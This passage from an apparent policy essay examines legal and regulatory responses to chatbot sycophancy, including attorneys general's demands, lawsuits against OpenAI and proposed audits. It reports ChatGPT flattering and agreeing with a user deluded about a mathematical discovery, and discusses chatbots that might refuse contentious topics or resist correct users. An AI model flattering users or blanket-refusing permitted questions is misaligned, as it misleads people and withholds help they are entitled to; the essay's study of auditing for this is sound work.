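US states have targeted sycophancy more directly. In a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) defined it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. They took much of this definition from OpenAI's description of the withdrawn update. They asked for 16 safeguards, such as tests before release, outside audits, published results and procedures for recalling a harmful model. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* says the coalition wanted companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. The letter was not binding, but the Attorneys General warned that inadequate safeguards might break existing state laws.

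Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under its deceptive and unfair trade practices law, and also accused them of creating a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes sycophancy as a feature designed to draw users into longer conversations, regardless of truth or safety. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". By itself, that ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is the correct answer to many questions.

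The case of Allan Brooks is more telling. He came to believe, falsely, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update could help either side in such a dispute. The company says that it did not intend the behaviour and withdrew the update within days, but also that it overrode its testers' doubts because users liked the model.

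Eleven days after Florida sued, 42 attorneys general jointly subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including sycophancy (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*). OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). On 14 October eight more states sued. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer (People's Daily Online, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). The company replied that policies should apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

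These suits focus on children, suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice. Someone who leaves a chat slightly surer of her views on gun control has no comparable injury to show a court, so consumer law is unlikely to address ordinary motivated reasoning directly. The suits could still reduce it indirectly if a company that loses or settles makes its chatbot less agreeable for everyone.

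### How well does the evidence support the main proposals?

Cheng and colleagues want developers to audit chatbots for sycophancy before release, and the attorneys general also want independent auditors whose work regulators can review. The GPT-4o update is the best argument for this, because OpenAI had no such test and missed the problem. Nobody seems to have shown that audits lead to chatbots that entrench people less, but audits would at least be cheap. To detect a rise in agreement from 50% to 55% of answers with 80% probability, an auditor needs about this many test prompts for each version of a model:

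16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600

Software can run that many quickly. Measuring the effect on people's opinions is far harder because the likely shifts are small.

In an audit of a chatbot, the choice of prompts matters more than their number. A test that used only single questions from new users would miss the agreement that builds up through memory and repeated argument. Auditors would also have to repeat the test often because models change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

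Access to usage data would also help, because most experiments on chatbots last only one session. Under the Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large search engines to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which does not include private conversations.

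Even full conversation logs would not show what caused a change of opinion. Outside researchers could test this only if companies let them randomly vary what users get, as Meta did for Nyhan and colleagues. Conversations can also contain medical and family secrets, so access to them needs stricter privacy protection than access to a list of visited websites.

The evidence for user controls over memory is weaker. OpenAI says that memory worsens the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a general increase. Jain and colleagues' results also varied widely between models. No experiment appears to have given people a memory switch and then measured their beliefs. Florida complains that ChatGPT's memory was on by default, and the default probably matters more than the switch, because people who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to change the setting.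 A narrower remedy would be to keep stored notes about a user's opinions out of factual answers while still using notes about, say, allergies.

The most direct evidence supports giving broad answers by default. Leung and Urminsky found that broad answers changed people's beliefs in both search and chat without seeming less useful. A company can use a prompt to make its chatbot give such answers. A legal requirement would be harder to justify, because the experiments tested single answers on subjects such as caffeine and ageing, and a crude rule requiring answers to cover both sides would produce false balance.

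The attorneys general requested a permanent warning on the chat screen, among other safeguards, but very similar banners had little effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. A warning may still be fair to users, but it is a poor substitute for changing the chatbot's answers.

### Who decides what counts as balance?

Any rule against one-sided answers seems to require officials to decide what a balanced answer is. Most US state attorneys general are elected politicians, and one who doubted climate science could press companies to give it less weight. Such a power could also extend well beyond one-sided answers. The letter of December 2025 covers sycophantic outputs and "delusional" ones, which it defines as anything false or likely to mislead. That definition would include every factual mistake a chatbot makes.

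Regulators can test chatbots for consistency. An auditor could ask a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, once as a worried sceptic and once as a firm supporter of vaccination, and check whether it gives the same facts with the same confidence. This would show whether the chatbot fits its facts to the user, without anyone having to rule on the right answer. But a chatbot that told everyone that vaccines cause autism would pass. Catching that requires a judgement about accuracy, which is easier to defend on vaccines than on abortion.

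Rules could also make chatbots less accurate. Agreeing with the user is often correct, and correct hints from the user made Xiao and Yu's models more accurate. A company afraid of fines might train its chatbot to resist users even when they are right. Some existing tests would encourage this. SycEval, a test Iyer describes, classed 58% of the chatbot interactions in its sample as sycophantic, counting cases in which the chatbot switched to a correct answer after the user objected as well as cases in which it adopted a mistake. A better audit would include both users who are right and users who are wrong, and penalize a chatbot for failing either group.

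Companies might instead refuse to let their chatbots discuss contentious subjects. A chatbot that refuses can't flatter its users, but they go back to a search engine, where they may type a one-sided query. Auditors could discourage this by counting how often chatbots refuse to answer as well as how often they agree with users.

Users may also want support, and a rule that took it away would do some harm. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, that a single default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Letting people choose a personality respects their different preferences, but if the choice also affects which evidence the chatbot presents, many will pick one on their own side, as most liberals and conservatives did when He and colleagues offered them two fact-checkers.

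For political questions, companies can probably separate how a chatbot validates users from which facts it gives them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the facts made people more extreme, not the validation, so a chatbot could be as warm as the user likes and still give everyone the same evidence. This is harder in a personal quarrel. Someone who asks whether she was right to cancel on a friend is asking for approval, and a chatbot can't both give and withhold it. But it can acknowledge that she is upset and still ask how her friend saw the evening.
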